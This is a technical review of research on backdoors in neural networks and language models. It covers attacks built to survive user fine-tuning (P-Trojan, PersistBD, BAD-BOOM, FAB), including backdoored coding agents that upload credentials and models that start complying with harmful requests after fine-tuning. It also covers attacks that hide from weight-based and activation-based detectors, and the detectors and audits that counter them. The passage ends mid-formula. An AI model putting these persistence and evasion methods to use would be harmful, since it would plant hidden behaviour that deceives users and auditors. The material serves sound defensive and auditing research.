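Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, classify federated backdoors by δ, the average distance between malicious and honest updates. Defences that reject or limit outliers work best when δ is large. Fine-tuning the combined model on a little clean data works best when δ is small, because a weakly implanted backdoor takes less change to remove.

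Suppose outlier detection stops every attack with δ above 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3. An attacker can evade both by aiming for a δ of 4. If better fine-tuning could remove every backdoor with δ up to 6, no value of δ would evade both defences. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences covers every value of δ. Their experiments support this for the attacks they tried, but do not prove it.

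They classify Neurotoxin as a small-deviation attack. *FedSurrogate* (2026) similarly describes it as harder to detect by looking for updates with unusual directions or sizes. Fenaux and colleagues combined each of three outlier defences with fine-tuning on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, 4% of the training data. Neurotoxin's ASR against these combinations was 3% to 4%, even when 8 of the 20 devices were malicious.

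With the defence, clean accuracy in these tests was between 74.5% and 78.2%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model under one of their own attacks, also with 8 malicious devices. The defence also requires the server to have its own clean data and to see each device's update. Zhang, Panda and colleagues had argued that deployed systems hide individual updates through secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum. But Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use it.

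The theory does not fully explain why the defence worked, because δ measures only the size of the deviation, not which weights it changes. Gentle fine-tuning on ordinary data might barely affect the weights that honest updates rarely change. The fine-tuning in this defence starts with a high learning rate, which may change those weights enough to remove the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues tested Neurotoxin only against the combined defences, so it isn't clear whether the fine-tuning or the outlier detection stopped it.

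## Surviving fine-tuning after a model is released

An attacker who publishes a finished model must make its backdoor durable before release. In federated learning, an attacker can study each combined update, as in Neurotoxin, and strengthen the backdoor in later rounds. After release, the attacker can neither see the user's updates nor add to them. The attacker also doesn't know what data the user will fine-tune the model on, for how long, or by which method. But no server averages the attacker's changes with honest ones, and the attacker can take as long as necessary to prepare the model.

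### How fine-tuning erases a backdoor

Ordinary backdoors often fade quickly. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) backdoored three Qwen coding models used as agents to fix software bugs. When the code contained a certain comment, the agent tried to upload a file of credentials to the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at first, but 3,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on successful bug fixes cut it to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning after that changed it by at most one percentage point in the main test.

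Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) only from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on new data then lowered it to 2%. The new data consisted of failed attempts at fixing bugs, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

A simple approximation shows what an attacker can do about this. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D in the direction that lowers the clean loss. Let g be the length of the backdoor loss's gradient, θ the angle between that gradient and the clean loss's gradient, and c the curvature of the backdoor loss along the path. Then

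change in backdoor loss ≈ −D·g·cos θ + ½cD²

With D = 0.5 and g = 1, the changes are:

| | c = 4 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ = −0.2 (gradients conflict) | +0.600 | +0.225 |
| cos θ = 0.6 (gradients agree) | +0.200 | −0.175 |

The attacker can therefore align the two gradients, reduce the curvature, or start with a backdoor loss so low that the backdoor still works after the loss rises. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar bound for backdoors in models that match images with text. When the model has learned the backdoor well, g is close to zero, so curvature matters more than alignment, at least at first.

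### P-Trojan

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Trojan, an attack designed to make clean fine-tuning reinforce the backdoor. The attacker chooses a target task and searches for a trigger that makes the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the task's clean gradient. To keep the search manageable, P-Trojan compares the gradients at the last layer's output instead of over all the weights. The attacker then trains the backdoor in the ordinary way with that trigger.

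The target task was classifying film reviews from SST-2, and the backdoor made the model refuse to answer. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the search raised the cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.60. The researchers then fine-tuned in two rounds, as a user might, first on clean film reviews and then on maths problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP).

They compared P-Trojan with BadEdit, ordinary poisoning with a rare-token trigger, and poisoning with a trigger optimised only to lower the backdoor loss. The table gives the results for the two larger models. The last two columns show clean accuracy after both rounds.

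| Model and attack | ASR at release | ASR after reviews | ASR after maths and code | SST-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no backdoor | – | – | – | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary poisoning | 46% | 0% | 0% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% | 94.9% | 55.2% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% | 94.0% | 54.2% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no backdoor | – | – | – | 92.4% | 11.1% |
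| Ordinary poisoning | 87% | 4% | 2% | 93.4% | 11.0% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% | 93.8% | 14.2% |
| BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 13.0% |

Cui and colleagues report persistence of 99% to 100% for P-Trojan on all three models. They define persistence as the final attack success rate (ASR) divided by the ASR at release. By this measure, BadEdit also scores 98% and 100% on two of them, although its backdoor worked only about half the time. Cui and colleagues followed BadEdit's original set-up, where the target for this task was a sentiment label. If they kept that target, a model with no backdoor would also have an ASR of about 50%, so a steady ASR would not be evidence that a backdoor had survived.

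P-Trojan's result depends on favourable conditions. In the second round, the training data for the two larger models included 2,000 clean film reviews, which a user might add to stop the model forgetting the earlier task. When the researchers left out these reviews, the Qwen model's ASR fell to 67% and its accuracy on reviews to 81%. They conclude that trying to preserve an old skill can also preserve a backdoor attached to it.

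The first round of fine-tuning, on the attacker's own target task, may be closer to the best case for P-Trojan because the attacker aligned the trigger with that task, although the P-Trojan paper describes it as the worst case. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the user's update follows the target task's clean gradient, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning on maths or code. The test with the rounds reversed gives better evidence. P-Trojan's attack success rate was 99% after fine-tuning on maths and code and 98% after the later round on reviews, although the paper doesn't state whether the first of these rounds included film reviews.

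The independent evidence is much weaker. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, the attack succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same test.

P-Trojan did not lower any of these clean scores on Llama. On Qwen, the final model scored 18 points lower on maths than the model without a backdoor, while the model with the less persistent backdoor, which used the loss-optimised trigger, scored only 4 points lower. When the rounds were reversed, Qwen scored 58.2% on maths and the backdoor still worked, so a persistent backdoor does not have to cause such a large drop. The 18-point drop could be the result of one bad training run, since the paper reports no repeats. At release, Cui and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on film reviews, which could not have revealed damage to maths or code. On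 that test, Qwen scored 93.8% with P-Trojan and 95.7% with the loss-optimised trigger.

### Strengthening a backdoor before release

Zhan and colleagues also developed PersistBD, which trains a backdoored model further before release. One loss strengthens the backdoor and another preserves clean behaviour. A third measures the clean loss after a small hypothetical step towards a stronger backdoor. Lowering this third loss makes the user's own fine-tuning more likely to move the weights in that direction.

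After the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR was 76%, compared with 20% with the ordinary backdoor. The gains were smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model (22% against 7%) and the 30-billion-parameter model (36% against 8%).

Zhan and colleagues conclude that PersistBD did not reduce the agents' ability to fix bugs compared with the ordinary backdoor, but they base this on scores after the developer's training. At release, the 7-billion-parameter model with PersistBD solved 3 of 300 test problems, and the one with the ordinary backdoor solved 13. After training, each model solved 27. Differences at release were small for the other two model sizes.

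The released model also issued the attacker's command on 5 of 100 clean inputs, which a user would probably notice, since the command sends out credentials. When trained without the loss that preserves clean behaviour, the model did so on 87 of them, and without the loss that uses the imaginary step, on 99. The tests after reinforcement learning found no such commands on clean inputs. For this model, the backdoor's persistence came with more training and with side effects that were no longer detected after the developer's own training.

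Implanting the ordinary backdoor already cut the number of problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20. No control model was trained on the same data without the poison, so it isn't clear how much of this drop the backdoor caused. The clean 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems, so the test could not detect any loss from implanting the backdoor in it.

### A wider low-loss region

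In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse of ordinary backdoors during fine-tuning to the shape of the backdoor loss. A backdoor's basin is the set of weights around the backdoored model at which the backdoor loss stays low and the attack success rate (ASR) stays high. To map it, they shifted a model's weights by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss at each point. Ordinary poisoning often left the model in a narrow basin with steep sides, so even modest fine-tuning could push it out.

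Suppose the backdoor loss rises by ½cx² when fine-tuning moves the weights a distance x, and the backdoor fails once the rise exceeds 0.5. The backdoor then survives moves of up to 0.1 if the curvature c is 100, and up to 1.0 if c is 1. Fine-tuning that moves the weights by 0.3 would break the first backdoor but not the second. Neurotoxin's backdoors also have lower curvature, but here the attacker aims for it directly.

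Their attack, BAD-BOOM, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over w: the largest value of L(w + ε) for any change ε no longer than ρ

Here w is the model's weights, L is the training loss and ρ is the neighbourhood's radius. Zhao and colleagues argue that this works poorly for backdoors because it treats all weights alike, whereas a backdoor usually depends on a small, sensitive set. BAD-BOOM uses Fisher values, the measure of importance from elastic weight consolidation, to allow larger changes in the weights that matter most to the backdoor. This stretches the neighbourhood into an ellipsoid, longest in the directions where the backdoor is most fragile.

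*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* tests whether BAD-BOOM survives fine-tuning on film reviews, maths problems or general instructions, using three language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and several kinds of trigger. It reports that the attack consistently kept a high attack success rate and "competitive utility". "Competitive utility" is a weaker claim than unchanged clean behaviour. Because the baselines included ordinary training and plain sharpness-aware training, the experiments could show whether a wider region lowers average clean accuracy, but not how many individual answers changed. The method also needs more computation, because each training step normally requires a second gradient at the shifted weights.

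A wider region may not fully explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, backdoors that started with a lower loss survived much better. Attack success rates after fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95% across the backdoors, even though gradient alignment was nearly constant. A fair test of width would therefore compare backdoors with the same starting loss.

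Measured width also depends on which directions are tested. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger language models tolerate random changes to their weights better than smaller ones do, but remain sensitive to changes in the worst directions. A backdoor that survives shifts in two chosen directions may still fail when fine-tuning moves the weights in another. Fine-tuning can also move the weights out of the narrow region where the backdoor works while keeping them in the wider region that supports the model's general abilities, so good benchmark scores after fine-tuning do not show whether the backdoor is still there.

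### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

FAB, the fine-tuning-activated attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general instructions, and measures how far the copy is from showing the behaviour. It then uses the copy's gradient to adjust the original. A KL penalty on clean inputs keeps the original close to a reference model. Another loss encourages the behaviour to appear after random weight changes, so that activation depends less on how the user trains the model.

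Suppose a behaviour appears when one weight exceeds 1.0, and simulated fine-tuning raises that weight by 0.3. The KL penalty pushes the released model's weight below 1.0, and the loss on the fine-tuned copy pushes it above 0.7. If the weight settles at 0.8, the released model behaves normally, but fine-tuning raises the weight to 1.1 and the behaviour appears. A user whose training lowered the weight would never see the behaviour.

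The table shows how often the behaviour appeared before and after fine-tuning on four datasets.

| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Phi-2 with FAB | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Same model without FAB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B with FAB | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
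| Same model without FAB | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 with FAB | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Same model without FAB | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% | Not tested |

The rows without FAB matter most for harmful requests, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety behaviour. Training on general instructions teaches the model to give ordinary, helpful answers, and it hardly changed advertising or refusal.

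The attack showed clear limits in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, although they describe it as robust to the user's fine-tuning choices. For advertising on Llama-3.2-1B, changing the learning rate or optimiser, or using LoRA, brought the attack's success rate below 10% on every dataset. Fine-tuning on maths for five times as many steps reduced it from 26.1% to 8.2%.

FAB needs much more training than an ordinary backdoor because every real training step includes dozens of simulated ones. When training was stopped a quarter of the way through, Llama-3.2-1B advertised in 11.2% of answers before fine-tuning, and the rate fell after fine-tuning on all three datasets. With the full training, the rate was 0.6% before fine-tuning and between 19% and 53% after. Between the quarter point and the end of training, the model's score fell from 56.1 to 53.2 on science questions but rose from 57.6 to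 62.4 on medical questions. The unattacked model scored 59.0 on science questions and 57.6 on medical questions.

Some backdoors reduced clean performance more. One that made Llama-3.2-3B comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning lowered the released model's programming score from 56.7 to 42.7 and its maths score from 68.5 to 56.4. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points, so an evaluator who used only that test would have missed the other declines.

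The strength of the KL penalty affected both how well the backdoor was hidden before fine-tuning and how strongly fine-tuning activated it. With the weakest penalty, Phi-2 refused 95.8% of harmless requests before any fine-tuning. With a penalty ten times as strong, it refused 5.0% before fine-tuning and 83.4% after maths training. With a penalty fifty times as strong as the weakest, it refused 10.0% before and 22.5% after, so too much regularisation weakened the attack without hiding it better. At the strongest setting, Phi-2's maths score was still about 3 points below the reference model's.

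Defenders can also test for the dormant behaviour. Rounding the attacked Llama-3.2-1B's weights to 4 bits raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, though rounding them to 8 bits had almost no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights also activated the behaviour. An auditor can try both methods without knowing what data a user will train on.

### When to measure clean behaviour

Fine-tuning can restore the clean accuracy lost to a backdoor without removing the backdoor. In one image-classification test in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 74.1%, against 80.2% for the clean model. One pass of fine-tuning on about 500 clean images raised it to 79.1%, but the attack success rate was still above 99% after 20 passes. With a different network and dataset, however, the attack success rate fell to 3.1%.

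BadEdit produced a similar pattern in the smallest model Cui and colleagues tested. Accuracy on clean film reviews was only 70.2% at release but rose to 90.3% after fine-tuning on clean reviews, close to the 91.6% of a model without a backdoor. The ASR fell from 69% to 48%. Someone who measured accuracy only after fine-tuning would have missed a loss of about 20 points.

Testing only at release can miss FAB's unwanted behaviour, which is rare before fine-tuning. An auditor should compare the released model with the clean one, fine-tune both in the same way on several kinds of data, and compare them again. If only a fine-tuned version is available, the auditor cannot see damage that fine-tuning has already repaired.

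## Traces left in the weights

A backdoored model can behave normally on every clean input an auditor tries and still have unusual weights. Inspecting the weights is attractive because they contain the backdoor whether or not anyone knows the trigger. Attackers have responded by training backdoored models to resemble clean ones internally as well as in behaviour. A 2022 competition tested how well this works for small image classifiers.

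### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In one track of the competition, Mazeika and colleagues asked entrants to build backdoored networks that detectors would miss. Each team submitted 200 classifiers of digits. The organisers chose the triggers and target labels, and every backdoor needed an attack success rate (ASR) above 97%.

The organisers scored the networks with three detectors. One used a network's accuracy, and another tested whether random triggers pushed its outputs towards one class. The third, MNTD, trained a classifier on the networks' outputs for optimised inputs. A team's score was the highest AUROC among the three, so a lower score meant the backdoors were harder to detect.

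| Backdoored networks | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive design | 73.9% |
| Third place (HRI) | 54.2% |
| Second place (NJUST) | 52.6% |
| First place (Di Tang) | 49.3% |

The organisers' own design combined the similarity penalties described earlier with a penalty for responding to the wrong trigger. All three detectors performed at or below chance on the winning entry.

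However, the scoring rewarded entrants for pushing AUROC below 50%, which does not make a network harder to detect. Suppose a detector treats low accuracy as suspicious, and an attacker makes the backdoored networks slightly more accurate than the clean ones. The AUROC might fall to 20%, but a defender who reversed the detector's scores would get 80%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw affected the accuracy and random-trigger detectors. After allowing for it, they still found the winning networks harder to detect than their own. MNTD performed at chance, although it had trained on the submitted networks.

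For the final round, the organisers used NJUST's method to backdoor half of a new set of 1,000 digit classifiers. According to the competition page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants from a separate detection track then had three days and five submissions to identify the backdoored ones. The table compares their results with three baselines. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes many images into one class, and ABS looks for neurons that respond abnormally to artificial stimulation.

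| Detector | AUROC, detection track | AUROC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Exness (entrant) | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| Best entrant | 99.98% | 100% |

Two teams, IUB and Di Tang, reached 100% in the final round on networks that two of the baselines could not tell apart at all. If a backdoor evades existing detectors, that is therefore weak evidence that a new detector will miss it too.

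### How a classifier can read parameters

In the detection track, the Exness team calculated summary statistics for each layer's parameters, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists. This worked well on three of the four image datasets. In the final round, IUB applied a deep network designed for time series directly to the parameters.

Summary statistics can expose a backdoored network even when it was trained to stay close to clean ones. A classifier can detect the change if it is large compared with the variation among clean networks. Suppose the standard deviation of one layer's weights is typically 0.100 in clean networks and varies by about 0.001 between them. If the backdoor raises it to 0.104, the change is only 4%, but it is four times the normal variation.

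There is no simple rule for whether a backdoor raises or lowers a network's weight statistics. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. But on one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weight matrices was useless for telling backdoored networks from clean ones. A classifier given each matrix's size separately was right 64% of the time.

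Their own detector is a linear classifier that takes individual weights as inputs. The order of a network's hidden neurons is arbitrary, so if three weights in one network are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, an equivalent network might have them in the order −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. A classifier that compares the first weight of each would register a meaningless difference. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this problem but discards their positions. The table gives the AUROC on networks from the 2022 challenge.

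| Networks | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 44% | 90% |

Sorting the neurons can also make detection worse. When all the networks had been fine-tuned from one public model, their neurons were already in a common order, and sorting lowered the AUROC for one architecture from 100% to 80%. In such cases, Huster and colleagues got better results by subtracting the public model's weights and not sorting.

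### What the entrants had that an auditor lacks

These classifiers learned from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks. The challenge supplied 250 examples for each dataset, and Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50. Someone auditing a single downloaded model has no such examples. They could train their own networks as examples, but would have to guess how the attacker worked.

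A detector may still work well when its designers guess the wrong type of trigger. When Huster and colleagues trained their detector on one type of trigger and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 83% and 100%. But in a round of a US government competition where the training and test networks differed more, its AUROC fell to 52%.

The classifiers may also have detected something other than the backdoor. The challenge's backdoored networks had an extra stage of fine-tuning with unusual losses, and Mazeika and colleagues do not mention fine-tuning the clean networks in a similar way. Any mark left by the extra training would have helped the classifiers, but an auditor could find the same mark in a harmless model.

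An AUROC of 100% means only that every backdoored network scored higher than every clean one. To judge a single model, an auditor also needs to know what score counts as suspicious, which again requires examples.

The final-round networks were tiny, and backdoors seem harder to detect in larger ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on the multi-year government programme behind that competition. A classifier based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 95% to 99% in five of seven later rounds, which included malware detection, reinforcement learning and language tasks. In the other two it was 72% and 75%. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

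They attribute this to spare capacity. Fitting a backdoor into a network that needs all its weights for its main task changes some of them noticeably, but in a network with capacity to spare, many tiny changes can add up to one strong response to the trigger. They add that the comparison is confounded, because larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from and so require more examples.

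### Spreading a backdoor over many neurons

More recent attacks are designed to hide in the weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) first tested 12 earlier image attacks, many of them designed to hide the trigger or the model's internal response to it. On CIFAR-10, every one failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the weights. The attacks relied on a few neurons that responded much more strongly to the trigger than the rest, which gave the defences a clear target.

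The Grond attack weakens channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input. A channel is a group of weights that produces one feature. After each pass through the training data, Grond estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, then replaces the weights of any outlier with the layer's average. If most channels score about 1.0 and one scores 2.5, that one is reset, and the next pass has to rebuild the backdoor using other channels as well. Repeating this spreads the backdoor across the network.

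The table shows the average ASR that remained after the defences on CIFAR-10. Narcissus was the earlier attack that held up best.

| Attack | No defence | After pruning (4 methods) | After fine-tuning (5 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

Some of Grond's resilience probably comes from its trigger, a faint pattern optimised to push a separate clean model towards the target class. The earlier attacks Narcissus and AdvDoor use triggers made in a similar way. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, AdvDoor kept an average ASR of 86.7% against three defences, not far below Grond's 92.2%. If a trigger partly works on a clean model, repairing the weights can't be expected to bring its ASR to zero. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the triggers of a different attack, which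 also survived every defence tested, worked on the clean model too, but less reliably.

Xu and Koffas also report that Grond evaded five detectors that judge whole models, all of which try to reconstruct the trigger. None is a classifier trained on the weights of other Grond models, the kind of detector that overturned the apparent result in 2022. Their tests show that Grond resists many existing defences, but they don't show whether its weights can be distinguished from those of a clean model.

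### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor of a language model often has the public model it was fine-tuned from, which the challenge's entrants did not have. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's easily exposes a very small edit, such as Tanveer's to Phi-2. But ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, so the auditor has to work out what the changes do.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested a way of finding backdoors from the weights alone on Gemma 3 270M, a small open model that had been fine-tuned to write code. The backdoor made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script measures which words the weight changes promote, without running any text through the model, and lists the strongest effects on one page. A language model then reads the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant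 to achieve, and looks for anything the description does not cover. One row of such a page showed that the changes promoted "invalid" where an address would normally end in "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tuned models did.

The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, the reader flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence.

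The false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If 1% of the models under review had backdoors, these rates would produce about 85 correct flags and 217 false ones per 10,000 models, so only 28% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

The method was less successful with other backdoors. It found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address and none of 12 that changed a single character. It also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA's add-on matrices (adapters). Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

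A behavioural test that took little compute did better. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, listed the words that had become more likely, and gave the list to the same reader. The reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The defender in these tests does not know the trigger, so the backdoors had also changed word probabilities on ordinary inputs. The model might never have written the affected words, and an auditor who looked only at the finished code could easily have missed the change.

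Clean fine-tuned models are also useful references, alongside the base model. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model was given pairs of fine-tuned models, one clean and one backdoored, and identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it was given each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17. The 2026 method addresses this partly by using clean models that the auditor fine-tunes. Bulut trained these on similar tasks with the same settings as the suspect models, but in practice an auditor may not know the supplier's settings.

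All these comparisons assume that the reference is clean. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that signed files can reveal tampering after release but not a backdoor inserted by the authorised builder.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters

An adapter contains only the changes made by fine-tuning, so there is no need to subtract the base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on five statistics from each of four matrices in one layer. Several of these statistics measure how concentrated the change is. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions of change, each with a strength called a singular value. If the values are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest direction accounts for 80% of the total, whereas with 4, 3 and 3 it accounts for 40%. A backdoor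 that links one trigger to one response tends to produce a concentrated change, as in the first example.

The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters for each of three language models. Bulut's method found no backdoored adapters, but it had no backdoored examples to learn from. This classifier was trained on 100 backdoored adapters for each model, along with 400 clean ones. Training and testing also used the same two kinds of trigger. Only 50 of the test adapters for each model were clean, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with seeing no false alarms.

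The size of the change alone was a poor indicator of a backdoor, with an average AUROC of 57% to 61% across the four matrices. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The most useful statistic evidently depends on the model and how the adapters were trained, so an auditor can't safely reuse a threshold from either paper.

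### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject leaves traces that appear even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words of each sample, then converted it into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "Culinary". Adding an amplified version of the difference to the model's activity made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

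An AI agent used these clues to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30%, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. The clues were still useful when the comparison was with a version of the model from before its chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact model that the training started from.

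Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making text about baking more likely. They found that removing this bias made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore comes with a real side effect, though perhaps one too small to notice in the model's answers.

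An attacker can weaken the trace by mixing other data into the training set. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the subject reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. In one of the three models, the mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

The models in these experiments had no triggers, so the results do not give a detection rate for backdoors. Backdoor training usually mixes triggered examples with many clean ones, and a similar mixture hid the trace in these experiments. An attacker could also directly penalise differences in internal activity, so the clearest traces are likely to come from careless attacks.

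Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter on many artificial weight changes with known effects. When added to a fine-tuned model, the adapter makes the model describe how it has changed. In a proof of concept, models with the adapter described their hidden behaviours accurately, but the adapter has to be compatible with the model under review.

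### Working without a clean reference

An auditor who has only the suspect model has fewer options. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes an early test for image classifiers that needs no data or other models. The final layer has a set of weights for each class, and the test checks whether one class stands out. Using one value per class, it divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If nine classes have values from 0 to 0.05 and the tenth has 0.15, the gap is 0.10 and the range is 0.15, so the ratio is 0.67. The test caught every backdoored model on the commonly used datasets, but it assumes the attack has a single target class. That assumption does not carry over easily to a language model, whose backdoor may produce a whole passage of text.

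One of the pruning methods Xu and Koffas tested also needs neither clean data nor a reference. It removes channels that amplify their input unusually strongly. It cut the ASR below 10% for nine of the 12 earlier attacks, but left Grond's at 87.9%. This might be expected, since Grond suppresses those channels during training.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions of change, then monitor the model's internal activity along those directions. They record the normal range on ordinary conversations and flag any input that produces activity outside that range. The method cannot warn an auditor about a backdoor before the model receives an input containing the trigger.

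With the base model available, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, while flagging less than 1% of ordinary ones. The ninth figure was 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary conversations. They then repeated the test on five of the models without subtracting the base weights:

| Backdoored model | Triggered prompts flagged, with base | Triggered prompts flagged, without base |
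|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Without the base model, the method also flagged about 10% of ordinary inputs, so on models 1 and 4 it did no better on prompts than random flagging. On models 2 and 5 it still caught everything. An auditor without the base model would not know which kind of model they had, so they could not treat a lack of alarms as evidence that the weights were clean.

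## What it costs to hide a backdoor's internal activity

Some detectors measure a model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes an input. An attacker can respond by adding a term to the training loss that penalises unusual activity. How much this weakens the backdoor depends largely on which inputs the penalty covers and what it compares their activity with.

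### Why penalties on triggered inputs conflict with the backdoor

Penalizing changes in the model's internal activity on clean inputs need not interfere with the backdoor, because the attacker already wants the model to work as before when the trigger is absent. The same penalty on triggered inputs requires the model to act differently while its internal activity stays the same.

Suppose a model's internal activity consists of two numbers, a and b, and a triggered request gives a = 2 and b = 0 in the clean model. The output layer scores compliance higher than refusal by 4b − 2, so the clean model refuses, and the backdoor works only if the trigger raises b above 0.5. A training penalty on changes to the activity for clean inputs doesn't interfere with the backdoor, since b can stay at 0 whenever the trigger is absent. But a penalty on the triggered request's distance from (2, 0) does, because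 every working backdoor moves the activity more than 0.5 from that point. If the attacker only has to fool a detector that measures a, they can keep a at 2 and still raise b as much as the backdoor needs.

The attacker could instead make the output layer more sensitive to b. If the lead were 40b − 2, b would only need to exceed 0.05. But if b varies by 0.1 on ordinary inputs, the backdoor will activate on some of them.

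*When the World Lies* (2026) reports a similar problem in world models, which predict the effects of actions in simulated control tasks. With four kinds of trigger that the model could distinguish from clean inputs, clean performance stayed within 13 points of the original model's. With a fainter trigger, the internal activity for triggered and clean inputs overlapped. The attack still steered 95% of steps as intended but did not reliably preserve clean performance.

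### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean and trains a copy of it, the reference, to reproduce the suspect's activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Training minimises the average over those prompts of

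Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

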